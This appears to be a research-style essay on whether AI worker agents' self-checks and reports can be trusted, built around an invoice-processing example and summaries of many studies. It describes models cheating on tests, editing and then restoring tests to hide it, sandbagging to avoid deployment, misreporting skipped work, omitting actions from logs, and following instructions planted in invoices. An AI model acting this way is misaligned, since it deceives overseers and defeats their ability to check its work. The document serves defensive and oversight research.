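Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked solutions written by all three models. Gemini caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. It may have a blind spot for its own mistakes, or they may have been harder to find, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them. GPT-5 checked its own work more reliably than Gemini did, while Claude Sonnet 4 marked most steps as correct regardless of which model wrote them.

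Pandit and colleagues also found that each model usually marked a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly, and they take this as grounds for optimism. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can score as well at marking as at solving without finding a single error. If it writes ten steps, gets six right and approves all ten, it has also marked six correctly. A model that catches a few errors and rarely rejects a correct step will therefore do better at marking than at solving.

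Giving a model more room to reason about each step substantially improved its marking, but taking a majority vote among many quick judgements by one of the smaller models did not. A worker with limited compute for its self-check should probably use it on one careful pass.

### Why rereading adds little

Workers miss some of their own mistakes partly because they check their work with the same understanding of the task they had when they did it. A worker that mistakenly filled the "date" column with due dates will judge every entry correct, however carefully it rereads the invoices.

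Rereading doesn't supply missing knowledge either. Suppose a worker assumes the American order for the date 03/04/2026 on a British supplier's invoice and reads it as 4 March instead of 3 April. It will make the same mistake on the second reading unless something else on the page suggests the British order. In the olympiad test, the models that were better at finding errors were roughly those that were better at solving such problems, which suggests that checking work takes much of the ability needed to do it.

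The third obstacle is the worker's bias towards its earlier choices, which are still in its context. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by asking models to fix faults in real software and then rate the fixes. When a fix was presented in a new conversation as coming from a user, the ratings separated working fixes from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its fix in the same response that contained it, and to 0.92 when it rated the fix one turn later. The ratings rose mostly for broken fixes.

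Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the fix hardly changed its rating. The leniency came from seeing the fix in its own earlier output, and a larger reasoning budget didn't reliably reduce it. But an AUROC of 0.89 is still far better than chance, so the bias weakens a self-check without making it worthless. Khullar and colleagues used short tasks and did not test workers that had spent an hour on a folder of documents.

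Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put identical errors in two places, either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. The study calls the resulting gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own ÷ accuracy when the error is the user's)

For example, a model has a blind spot of 65% if it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own. The average blind spot across 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3, so the models knew enough to correct those.

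However, Tsui had planted those errors. Tsui also tested natural errors, which models had made and left uncorrected, by showing them to the models as if they came from a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The context therefore explains why models missed some natural errors, but they missed most of them in either context, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge. A worker's honest mistakes are natural errors too, so moving the check out of the worker's context would not by itself find most of them.

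### The claim that models cannot correct themselves

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a major source of scepticism about self-checks. The researchers asked models to review an answer and then answer again, with no outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but their software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the review once they matched. Without that help, the models sometimes changed right answers to wrong ones.

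The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) later narrowed the claim, concluding that self-correction works where reliable external feedback is available and that training on large amounts of data can also make it work. Tsui traced part of the failure to ordinary training conversations, which contain almost no instances of a speaker noticing an error and correcting it, while examples written by reasoning models contain dozens. Training a model on 5,306 such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error, without any training, reduced the average blind spot by 89%.

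Some models can now correct themselves unaided. GPT-5 found almost four in five of the wrong steps in the olympiad proofs without any tools. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) still calls self-correction in the same context "unreliable at best and harmful at worst", which is too strong for the best current models but a reasonable warning about checks that consist only of rereading. Training models to reason hasn't removed the problem, as Qwen3-Max-Thinking's false successes illustrate.

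### Checks that obtain new evidence

A self-check can do much better if it brings new information into the worker's context. For example, if the worker is convinced that it saved 40 rows to a table but it saved only 37, a script that counts the rows will return 37. The worker still has to interpret the result, but comparing 37 with 40 takes very little judgement, so a bias towards its own work is much less likely to affect the conclusion.

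Running a program's tests can reveal mistakes that a worker misses when it rereads its code, because the worker tends to see what it meant the code to do rather than what the code does. A failed test also shows the worker where to look, which a general feeling of doubt doesn't.

Several checks can reveal errors in the invoice table without relying on whether the figures look plausible. A script can add up the items on each invoice and compare the sum with the total. Many international bank account numbers contain two check digits, calculated from the rest of the number, so a script can detect a 7 misread as a 1 without reopening the invoice. The worker can also compare each account number with the one used for the same supplier last month.

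A new check helps only if a mistake could change its result. Running the same file reader again adds little, and a test the worker writes can repeat the worker's misreading of the assignment. A test also covers only what its author thought of. For example, if a folder contained the same invoice under two file names, the number of files would match the number of rows in the table, even though the table listed the payment twice.

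A designer can use the distinction to decide how much to rely on each part of a self-check. The table below applies it to common kinds of error. Its entries are inferences from the studies above and from how each check works, not measured rates.

| Type of error | Example | Rereading alone | With new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing item | 37 rows for 40 files | Often misses it | Catches it by comparing the table with the saved file list |
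| Action that had no effect | The table was never saved | Usually misses it | Catches it by opening the saved file |
| Wrong format | A date in the supplier column | Often catches it | Catches it with a script |
| Copying error | A 7 misread as a 1 | Usually misses it, because the figure looks plausible | Catches it with check digits, a sum or a second reading of the invoice |
| Error in calculation or logic | A total that leaves out the tax | Strong models catch many, weak models few | Catches it if a script can redo the calculation |
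| Unjustified claim | A rule tested on one invoice and applied to all | Weak models usually miss it | Catches it if the worker tests the other cases |
| Missing knowledge | 03/04 read as 4 March | Usually misses it | Catches it if the worker consults a source that settles the question |
| Misread assignment | Due dates instead of invoice dates | Usually misses it | Misses it if the worker wrote the test, may catch it if the coordinator did |
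| Fault outside the criteria | One invoice saved under two names | Catches it only by luck | Misses it unless someone thought to test for it |

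## Training a worker to report where it fell short

The self-check helps a worker notice its mistakes, but a worker may also know it fell short and not report it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found that nearly every coding agent that cheated on a task knew it was cheating. What these agents then told the user varied widely between models. Some models admit cheating or failure without special training. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model made 36 attempts at coding tasks whose tests contradicted each other, and it never hid a failure. In nine attempts it edited the contradictory test and said so. With only 36 attempts, the true rate of hidden failures could still be as high as about 8%.

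Developers can also train a model to admit its shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model writes a separate confession after its answer, and a grader scores the confession only for honesty.

### Why an admission normally costs the worker

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose a worker in training invents rows for the three damaged invoices, and a grader who sees only the table cannot tell. The hypothetical scores below show how admitting this would change the worker's total.

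| Scoring | Worker admits inventing the rows | Worker denies it |
|---|---|---|
| One grader scores the table and the report together | 2 | 10 |
| One grader gives the table 10, and another gives the report up to 5 | 15 | 10, or 15 if the second grader believes the denial |

When a single score covers both the table and the report, a worker loses points for admitting a fault the grader would have missed, so training teaches it to keep quiet. Scoring the two separately removes that penalty, because the worker gets 10 points for the table whatever it reports and 5 more for an honest report.

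The report must not raise the score for the table either. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) trained models that graded their own answers. When the model's grade was its reward, the reward climbed close to the maximum while accuracy stayed low. When the model still wrote a grade but the grade did not affect its reward, reward and accuracy stayed correlated. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that graders reward the report rather than the work when they credit an agent's claims without looking at the records behind them.

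The drawback of separate scoring is that the worker keeps its 10 points for a table with invented rows, while an honest table of 37 rows might have received seven. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare the method to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep what it gained. The training therefore teaches the worker to admit that it invented rows, but not to stop inventing them.

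To discourage the invention as well, a developer needs evidence other than the confession. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to detect cheating from a coding model's internal states while it wrote code. When they used the classifiers' scores as a strong penalty in training, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%.

A coordinator may reject a table after reading an honest confession. The method still works as long as nobody trains the worker on those decisions. If a developer later collects the accepted tables and rewards the worker for producing more like them, admitting shortfalls will again reduce the worker's reward.

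### What the confession contains

The model first finishes its answer. A system message, which carries instructions from whoever runs the model, then asks for a confession about that answer. OpenAI requires it to contain:

- every instruction, constraint and objective that the answer should have met, including those that nobody stated outright
- an analysis of whether the answer met each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.

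For the table with three invented rows, an honest confession could look like this:

| Objective | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every file has a row | Yes | 40 files, 40 rows |
| Every value comes from an invoice (implied) | No | The reader could not open invoice-08, invoice-19 and invoice-33, and the worker invented their rows |
| The report is accurate (implied) | No | The final message claimed that the worker had processed all 40 files |
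| Uncertainty | – | The assignment asked for one row per file and did not cover damaged files |

The worker has to list implied objectives as well as written instructions, because the coordinator may not have thought to forbid invented figures. If it listed only the written instructions, it could invent figures and still truthfully report that it had followed every instruction.

During training, a separate model grades the confession on whether its list of objectives is complete, its analysis is accurate and it covers the uncertainties. This grader doesn't need an answer key showing whether the model complied, so developers can use confessions in ordinary training tasks, including those where nobody knows the right answer, as well as in tests designed to provoke violations.

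### Why the model might not fool this grader too

A model that can fool the grader of its answer might also fool the grader of its confession. Barak and colleagues accept that the confession grader can make mistakes, but they hypothesize that honesty is usually the easier way to get the reward.

Their example is a hard programming problem that the model has a 10% chance of solving properly and a 50% chance of passing by tricking the tests, so it does better by tricking them. If the model then denies this in its confession, the denial might also succeed half the time. But if it admits the trick, it can show exactly how it did it, and a grader can confirm one specific fault much more easily than search a whole answer for unknown faults. If the admission convinces the grader more than half the time, it earns more on average than the denial.

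In general, training favors honest reports if the grader is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial. This should hold for the invented invoice rows, because the worker can support an admission by pointing to three error messages from the file reader, and the same messages would be evidence against a denial.

With a subtler shortcut, the worker might earn more by denying it than by admitting it. Suppose the worker suspects that "date" means the invoice date but enters the due dates because they are easier to find. If the grader would miss the shortcut 99 times in 100 and would misunderstand an honest explanation five times in 100, denial earns slightly more. The method therefore works best for blatant shortcuts that leave evidence.

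### How often the trained model confessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess when it failed to comply, then tested it on tasks unlike those it had trained on. The tests were designed to get the model to scheme, trick the grader, disobey instructions or make up facts. On average across the tests, the model failed to comply and then did not confess 4.4% of the time.

OpenAI defines the 4.4% as a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess, so it doesn't mean that the model confessed to 95.6% of its violations. If the model broke an instruction in half of its answers, it failed to confess to 8.8% of the violations. If it did so in only a tenth of them, it failed to confess to 44%. A coordinator needs to know the share of violations that go unconfessed, which corresponds to the false accept rate of a self-check. OpenAI describes the model as "very likely"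 to confess when it misbehaves, but an average across tests can hide large differences between them.

OpenAI reports that in almost all of the missed cases, the model was confused by ambiguous instructions or did not realise it had made a mistake, rather than trying to mislead. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no chain of thought (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer), so the method doesn't depend on readable reasoning.

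Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. The confessions changed little when the model had behaved well, but when it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to list a failed objective and less likely to write that it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. This is a useful gain, though it could come from a more thorough review as much as from greater honesty.

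Results got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging, or performing badly on purpose. The model had been told that a high score would prevent its deployment. In most of the missed cases, the trained model admitted that it had submitted wrong answers but did not explain that it was trying to avoid a high score. Barak and colleagues regard these cases as borderline. In the invoice example, the coordinator can reject three rows once the worker admits they are wrong. To decide whether to replace the worker, the coordinator would also need to know why the rows are wrong, and confessions seem less dependable for explaining this.

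### When the grader of the answer could be fooled

OpenAI also trained a model with a grader that was easy to fool because it was bad at counting. The tasks set word counts for each sentence, such as a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words, and the grader became less and less able to spot wrong counts.

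The same weak grader scored the confessions, with the opposite result. The model confessed more often as training went on, until it admitted nearly every wrong count. Barak and colleagues' explanation is that even a grader that counts badly can confirm a miscount once the confession points to the sentence.

This is the best evidence that separate rewards can keep a report honest while the work itself gets worse. But it is a favourable case, because a wrong word count is a definite fault that takes seconds to check, much like three invented invoice rows. A grader might struggle to confirm that an argument in a long legal memo is weak, even after the worker honestly admits it.

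### Flagging misbehaviour during the work

A confession comes after the worker has finished, when it may already have scheduled a payment, for example. Lee, Chen and Korbak (*Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, 2026) trained agents to report misbehavior while they are still working. They recorded agents that pursued a hidden side task alongside the user's task, and added a call to a reporting tool next to each action that served the side task. They trained GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on these examples, using about 400 pairs for each model.

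They tested the agents in 15 new settings, which included programming, system administration and office work. Their main measure was the share of runs in which the agent completed the hidden task and nobody detected it:

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

The agents almost never flagged harmless runs. Outside monitors of similar ability did worse overall, but the two methods caught different cases, so a coordinator gains from using both. When Lee and colleagues set the monitors to give false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, the monitors missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents had flagged.

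In most of these tests, the agent had instructions to misbehave. Lee and colleagues also tested a scenario without such instructions, in which the agent managed a company's email and discovered that an executive planned to replace it. The training still reduced undetected harm, and training on more examples reduced it further.

Lee and colleagues note that, unlike confessions, their method trains one specific action, which may be easier to learn than honesty in general, and needs no extra request after the task. But the agent has to raise the flag unprompted, out of habit, whereas a confession answers a direct question. The training examples also involve hidden side tasks, so they match a worker that diverts payments more closely than one that invents three rows to fill a table. In either case, the software should send the flag straight to the coordinator so that the worker can't leave it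 out of its report.

### Keeping the report apart from the work

Even when a model's report and its work are rewarded separately, training on one can change the other. Confession training adjusts the same weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that the model uses for its task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the reporting persona in added weights that are switched off while the model does the task, so training the persona can't change the work.

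*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds a third role, the observer, to the usual roles of user and assistant. The observer uses the same model as the assistant and can draw on the internal computation that produced the assistant's answer. But its training rewards only accurate answers about the assistant, checked against what the assistant actually does. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed to have run some code and repeated the claim when the user asked. The observer correctly answered that the assistant had not run it.

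Across tests of flattery, lying and cheating, the observer reached an average AUROC of 0.907, compared with 0.776 for asking the untrained assistant directly. Giving the assistant the same training without a separate role produced 0.877, so most of the gain came from the training. Two larger models trained on the same data to judge the assistant from outside reached only 0.684 and 0.647. This suggests a model can have useful information about its own behaviour that an outsider lacks. However, the test of cheating on coding tasks had only 40 cases, and all the results come from one model, Qwen3.6-27B.

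A large improvement may not require a separate channel. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) got their best results from general training against deception and from prompts that encourage honesty. In the observer study, general training reached 0.864 alone and 0.884 with an honesty prompt.

### Mistakes the worker does not know about

None of these methods lets a worker report a mistake it hasn't noticed. If it misread a 7 as a 1, it will honestly list the amount as correct in its confession. So the worker still needs the self-check, especially the parts that bring in new evidence.

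Punishing a worker for honest ignorance could even make its reports less honest. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give some false answers to factual questions and then admit that they were false. The honesty carried over to much harder situations. But when they used questions the model consistently got wrong, and trained it to say that answers it believed were false, most of this wider honesty disappeared. Training it to report what it believed restored much of it. A grader should therefore focus on what the worker could know, such as whether it opened a file, and leave the misread figures to other checks.

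A confession also covers only what someone asked about. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed structure may miss problems nobody anticipated, which a model's chain of thought might reveal. They see confessions and chains of thought as complementary.

Models can also confess to things they did not do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about habits such as inventing citations. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four habits that nobody had trained it to have on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. A coordinator that acted on false confessions would throw away good rows, and a grader that favoured long lists of faults could train a worker to make false confessions. Tests of confessions therefore need to measure both how often a worker omits real faults and how often it reports false ones.

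### A worker steered by text it read

OpenAI's tests mostly concern a model's own shortcuts and mistakes. A worker's reports may be less reliable when it has followed an instruction planted in an invoice.

The study by Li and colleagues comes closer to this case. They gave GPT-4.1 a secret aim in its system message, such as sending the user a suspicious link, and ordered it to keep the aim confidential. Before training, the model always denied having such an aim when asked directly. After training on 770 short examples, its answers almost perfectly distinguished runs with a secret aim from runs without one, and it falsely admitted to an aim in at most 1% of the runs without one. One drawback was that the trained model followed its system message over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for aims that a model acquires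 in training.

A worker can easily recognise a secret order, but a line in an invoice that gives new bank details may look like ordinary data. If the worker takes that line for a genuine correction, then as far as it knows it has nothing to confess, and it would honestly report that every bank account matches its invoice.

The coordinator can make the report more useful by asking the worker to list every instruction it acted on and where it read each one. The worker could then report "bank account taken from a note to AI readers in invoice-17" even if it did not realise anything was wrong. However, the note could also tell the worker to leave that entry out.

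## What a self-check is worth when the worker is compromised

A worker that follows a planted note can run the self-check, leave the note out of its report and return a pass. The coordinator then has exactly what an honest worker would have sent. What the pass is worth depends on how often compromised workers pass compared with clean ones. (A clean worker serves its assignment, though it may still make mistakes.)

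### What a pass changes

Bayes' rule turns these rates into the chance that a worker is compromised, given that it passed:

P(compromised | pass) = P(compromised) × P(pass | compromised) ÷ P(pass)

P(pass) is the share of all workers that pass, clean or compromised. Suppose that 2% of workers are compromised, that all of these pass their own self-check, and that 90% of clean workers pass too. An outside check also passes 90% of clean workers but only 20% of compromised ones. For 1,000 workers, these invented rates give the following counts:

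| | Self-check | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised workers that pass | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Clean workers that pass | 882 of 980 | 882 of 980 |
| Chance of compromise after a pass | 20/902, or 2.2% | 4/886, or 0.45% |
| Chance of compromise after a refusal | 0/98, or 0% | 16/114, or 14% |

Before the self-check, the chance that the worker was compromised was 2%. Passing the self-check raises it to about 2.2%, because some clean workers admit problems and fail, while no compromised worker does. Passing the outside check lowers it to about 0.45%.

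The 2% is a guess, and a designer is unlikely to know the real figure, but it doesn't affect whether a pass is evidence for or against compromise. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of compromise by the ratio of the compromised workers' pass rate to the clean workers' pass rate. A pass is evidence against compromise only if this ratio is below 1. The ratio is 1.11 for the self-check and 0.22 for the outside check, so only the outside check meets this condition.

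Making the self-check stricter doesn't turn a pass into evidence that the worker is honest. If a stricter check passed only half of the clean workers, and compromised workers still reported a pass every time, the chance of compromise after a pass would rise to 3.9%. The stricter check might still be worth having because it could catch more misread figures, and a pass can be good evidence that an honest worker made no mistake.

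The last row of the table depends on the assumption that compromised workers always pass the self-check, which would mean that every worker that reports a failure is clean. But a malicious worker could report a failure on purpose, for instance to get its part of the task moved to a different worker.

### Why discounting the report is not enough

A coordinator that knows some workers exaggerate can recover little by correcting for it, as *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) shows. In the paper's model, an agent earns a fee whenever a user gives it a task, even if it then fails. The agent knows its chance of success and reports either high or low confidence. Some agents always report honestly, and the others report whatever earns them the most.

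They prove that the second kind of agent won't settle on honest reporting in a two-round game. If the user believed every report, a failure after a confident report would look like bad luck, so the agent could claim confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation.

The researchers then put a language model in the agent's place and gave it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it was likely to fail. The researchers calculated that reports like these eliminate 68% of the user's potential gain from delegating. Of that loss, 71% comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knows how the agent behaves can't recover it. Similarly, a coordinator can learn to distrust passes in general but can't tell from them which tables are good.

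Coordinators don't usually pay their workers a fee. But a developer who trains workers to get their reports accepted creates much the same incentive.

### A worker steered by text

A compromised worker may still fail its self-check, and how often it does depends on what compromised it. The manipulation may affect only one step. Suppose a line in invoice-17 gets the worker to enter a different bank account, and the worker then returns to its assignment. It will run the self-check as intended, and a good check can catch the change.

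Comparing the table with the invoice won't catch the wrong account number, because the invoice contains it too. The worker would have to check the number against something that whoever planted it couldn't edit, such as a list of suppliers' accounts from the coordinator.

A self-check can also find side effects that the worker did not notice. For example, while trying to repair a damaged file, the worker may run a program that changes other files in the folder. If the worker saved a list of the files and their hashes before it started, it can compare the folder with that list at the end to find every difference. This works even if the worker suspects nothing, but the worker must still report what it finds.

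A planted instruction is usually still in the worker's context when the self-check begins, so it can influence both the check and the report. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, in which participants used planted instructions to steer all 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final response gave no sign of it.

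A worker's report can omit warning signs even when nobody has told the worker to hide them. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), coordinators that opened a forged file themselves noticed that it gave no source for its information, and they almost never relied on it. When a weaker model read the file for them, its report usually didn't mention the missing source. Errors did not increase when the worker was the same model as the coordinator, so the problem was the weaker reader, not delegation itself.

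Coordinators adopted a forged report more often when it came as a worker's result (102 of 120 trials) than when the same text came as a message from another agent (18 of 39). This is another reason to make the worker record where each important value came from and anything odd about that source.

### A worker whose training rewarded the wrong thing

Models sometimes cheat on the tests they are given. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run in the same setup (METR, 2026).

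A self-check can be surprisingly useful against cheating on tests. *Truthgate* gave three of Anthropic's models coding tasks with visible tests that no correct solution could pass, so any pass was a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 tasks, Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120. They passed by writing code to fit the particular test instead of solving the problem.

There were 55 cheats, including nine from runs in which the models expected a review. Each run ended with a request, in the same conversation, for the model to report what it had changed, why, and anything the user should know. The models admitted all 55 cheats. Sonnet and Opus had mentioned none of their 52 before that request.

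One plain question cut the share of cheating workers that looked clean from nearly all to none. With 55 cases, the true share could still be about 5%. The question's wording also invited disclosure, the models all came from one company, and the tasks were short. A model whose training rewarded a clean-looking final report might answer differently.

In a later set of 40 runs, Sonnet also corrected itself without any such question. In five of them, before running any tests, it wrote a report that they had passed. The tests then failed, and Sonnet corrected all five reports before it finished. It had no reason to hide the failures.

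### Fixed checks that the worker cannot alter

Part of the self-check can be a script that the worker starts but doesn't control. The script should send its result straight to the coordinator, so the worker can't misreport it. Even a malicious worker then has to produce a table that meets the script's conditions. The script is an independent verifier, although it may look like another step on the worker's list.

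Protecting the script's code and inputs is necessary but not always enough. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which created the tasks used in *Truthgate*, compared three levels of access to a task's tests. Agents that could read the tests but not edit them could still cheat by writing code to fit them. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to almost nothing, but it also made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, probably because tests are useful for honest programming too.

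For the invoices, a sensible compromise is to tell the worker the criteria but not which rows the coordinator will sample. The worker needs to know that account numbers must match the supplier list, but not that the coordinator will check rows 4, 11 and 29.

The script also has to run after the worker has stopped. In three of the *Truthgate* runs, Sonnet edited a test so that it would pass, ran it, and restored the original in its next step. The files it left behind showed no trace of the edit. The study's software therefore waited until the agent's environment had stopped, copied the files, and tested the copy. A coordinator can do the same with the table and the original invoices.

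*Truthgate* also used fixed checks for signs of cheating, such as edited tests or test values copied into the solution. These checks caught 27 of the 55 cheats. Many of the cheats they missed used a general-looking rule that happened to fit the test and contained none of its values. Similarly, a script that verifies the check digits of a bank account number will accept any valid number, including an attacker's.

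### Work left out and reported as done

Skipped work is hard to find because a report about it can still contain many true statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the proposed change it was supposed to update stayed the same. Of the false claims in the study, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and the most common kind described unfinished work as complete.

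Nothing about the "Done" report suggests malice, but a malicious worker could return one just like it. Both workers can truthfully say that the tests passed, and the malicious one will lie if asked whether anything is missing. Only someone who knows what the work should include, and checks for it, can detect the omission.

*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) examined ten repairs that agents in a live system had reported as done and marked as passed. A program checked only whether the code named in each report existed and whether the system used it in the stated place. Four of the ten failed, most often because the report gave the wrong location. Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate, and some of the four may have been sound repairs with careless reports.

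### Evidence the worker made itself

A compromised worker also writes its own evidence packet, so the packet can contain 37 matching account numbers, the names of two scripts and a page of output even if the worker never ran a check.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that this limit applies even to a worker that leaves entries out of its log but never invents one. Suppose a worker's log lists three emails, all of them allowed. The worker may have sent only those three, or it may also have sent a copy of the invoices to an outside address without logging it. The log is the same in both cases, so someone who reads only the log can't conclude that every email was allowed.

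Signing the log doesn't help, because a signature protects only what someone wrote down. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a code computed from the one before, doesn't help either, because it reveals only later changes. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which a hash chain over a system's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the system flagged all 28. The hash in an evidence packet can likewise show that the table hasn't changed since the check, but not that any check took place.

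To support a claim that nothing is missing, the coordinator needs a record from a program that the worker doesn't control and can't bypass. For example, a mail server that handles every outgoing message would list an email that the worker left out of its report. The software that runs the worker can also keep such a record, as long as the worker can't edit it. In all 16 agent frameworks that *Hearsay* (2026) examined, only this software writes the record. That is enough if the coordinator trusts the software and doubts only the worker. If someone may have tampered with the software too, careful reading is a poor substitute for another record. The best reader in that study noticed only half of the researchers' alterations.

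*Truthgate* used scripted agents to show that a worker can deceive a judge by falsifying the evidence it reads. One agent wrote a log of passing tests without running any. A simple judge that read the agent's report, logs and file changes accepted the log, but a judge that read the full transcript detected the deception. Another agent altered the transcript on its own machine to hide two actions. A judge that read the altered copy missed them, but a copy outside the agent's reach still included both. Because the agents were scripted, these results show only that such deception is possible. Sonnet never altered its transcript in the 40 runs that gave it the same opportunity.

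One entry in a compromised worker's log can be enough to show that something is wrong. If the log includes an email to an unknown address, the coordinator should take it seriously, because a worker has much less reason to invent evidence against itself than in its favour. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit that relies on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence", which is too sweeping for a worker's self-check. The proof by Zhao and colleagues applies to claims that everything is in order, not to reports of a problem.

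The table below lists what a self-check can and can't catch. The entries are inferences from these studies and from how each check works, not measured rates.

| What happened | Can the self-check catch it? | What would catch it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text changed one entry, and the worker then returned to its assignment | Yes, if it compares the entry with a source that the text's author could not edit | The same comparison by the coordinator |
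| A program changed files without the worker noticing | Yes, if the worker saved a list with hashes before it started | A comparison of the folder before and after |
| Planted text also influenced the check | Not reliably | A checker that never reads the planted text |
| The worker fitted its work to a test and knows it | Often, if the check asks directly | A hidden test |
| A malicious worker changed a value that a fixed script compares | Yes, if the worker cannot alter the script, its data or its result | – |
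| A malicious worker changed a value that no script compares | No | Another reading of the invoice |
| The worker skipped work on purpose and reported it as done | No | A list of expected items that the coordinator holds, or a look at the output |
| The worker left an action out of its log | No | A record from a program that the worker does not control |
| The worker invented the output of a check | No | Running the check again elsewhere |

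### Trials with a malicious worker

Mallick and colleagues measured how much the coordinator's response to a report of success matters. They paired their 14 tasks with 14 attacker objectives, which included ending the task early, deleting stored data and sending files to an outside address. Some objectives were impossible in some tasks, which left 164 combinations. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 820 attack trials for each system and model.

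The malicious worker was always the one that reads files, because every task uses it. For 13 of the 14 objectives, it put instructions for the rest of the system in its replies. For the other, it skipped its work and returned a generic message that the work was done, which is the closest case to a false pass on a self-check. This attack counted as successful only if the task ended with a wrong answer and nobody had noted the missing work or reassigned it.

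The researchers compared their own system, Kaer, with two others. Magentic-One has no special defences, and its coordinator reads every reply before it chooses the next step. ControlValve works the same way but allows only steps that fit rules it wrote before the task began. These are the results on gpt-5.6-sol:

| System | What the coordinator does with a success report | Skipped work went unnoticed | All attacks blocked | Tasks completed without an attacker |
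|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | Accepts it unread | 34% | 92.3% | 64.3% |
| Magentic-One | Reads it | 0% | 35.0% | 91.4% |
| ControlValve | Reads it, then checks the next step against its rules | 17% | 69.8% | 54.3% |

Skipping work succeeded in 34% of trials against Kaer and in none against Magentic-One. A worker that returned only "done" could fool a coordinator only if the coordinator didn't check the reply for a result. A worker that made up a convincing result would be harder to catch with that check.

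Magentic-One's coordinator was also the easiest to mislead. Because it read every reply, it read the malicious instructions too and blocked only 35.0% of all attacks. Kaer's planner never saw them because it receives only codes from the fixed list of failure conditions. The coordinator therefore needs someone to inspect the work without passing the worker's words to the planner.

Mallick and colleagues tried to do this with the output check described earlier, in which a model reads the output and passes only codes from the same list to the planner. They tested the check against a malicious worker that always reported success, as the calculation at the start of this section assumes. The share of attacks blocked rose from 86.6% to 96.8% on gpt-5.6-sol and from 87.0% to 96.8% on gpt-5.6-terra. (The starting figure for gpt-5.6-sol is below the 92.3% in the table because the worker in the table's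 trials could also report failure, which was less effective against Kaer.) On deepseek-v4-pro, the number of successful attacks fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

Attacks that depended on a false report of success, including those where the worker skipped work, almost disappeared. Most of the remaining attacks aimed to make the coordinator reassign the malicious worker's part of the task to a particular other worker. The check correctly rejected the malicious worker's output, and the coordinator then looked for a replacement and chose the one the attacker intended.

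Reassigning the job to a new worker counts as a success for the attacker, but it is also what a coordinator should normally do when it receives a bad table. The harm depends on what the new worker can do. The attacker gains little if the new worker can only read invoices, but if it can also schedule payments, the attacker has moved the job to a worker that can do more damage.

The check made little difference to ordinary task completion on the two gpt-5.6 models and increased completion on deepseek-v4-pro. It required an extra model call for every report of success.

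A malicious worker could try to persuade the checking model, which has to read its output. If the worker succeeded, Kaer would accept the output, as it would have without the check. If the worker failed, the planner would receive only codes that the worker could have sent on its own. The check therefore gives the worker no new way to influence the plan. But the attacks in these trials targeted the planner, so the check might block fewer attacks by a worker that targeted the checking model.

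The checking model also receives only the user's request, the assignment, the earlier results that the worker received, and the worker's output. In the invoice task, it would detect a missing table or an answer to a different question, but it could not detect one altered account number among 37 because it never reads the invoices.

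## Checks by a fresh session or a second model

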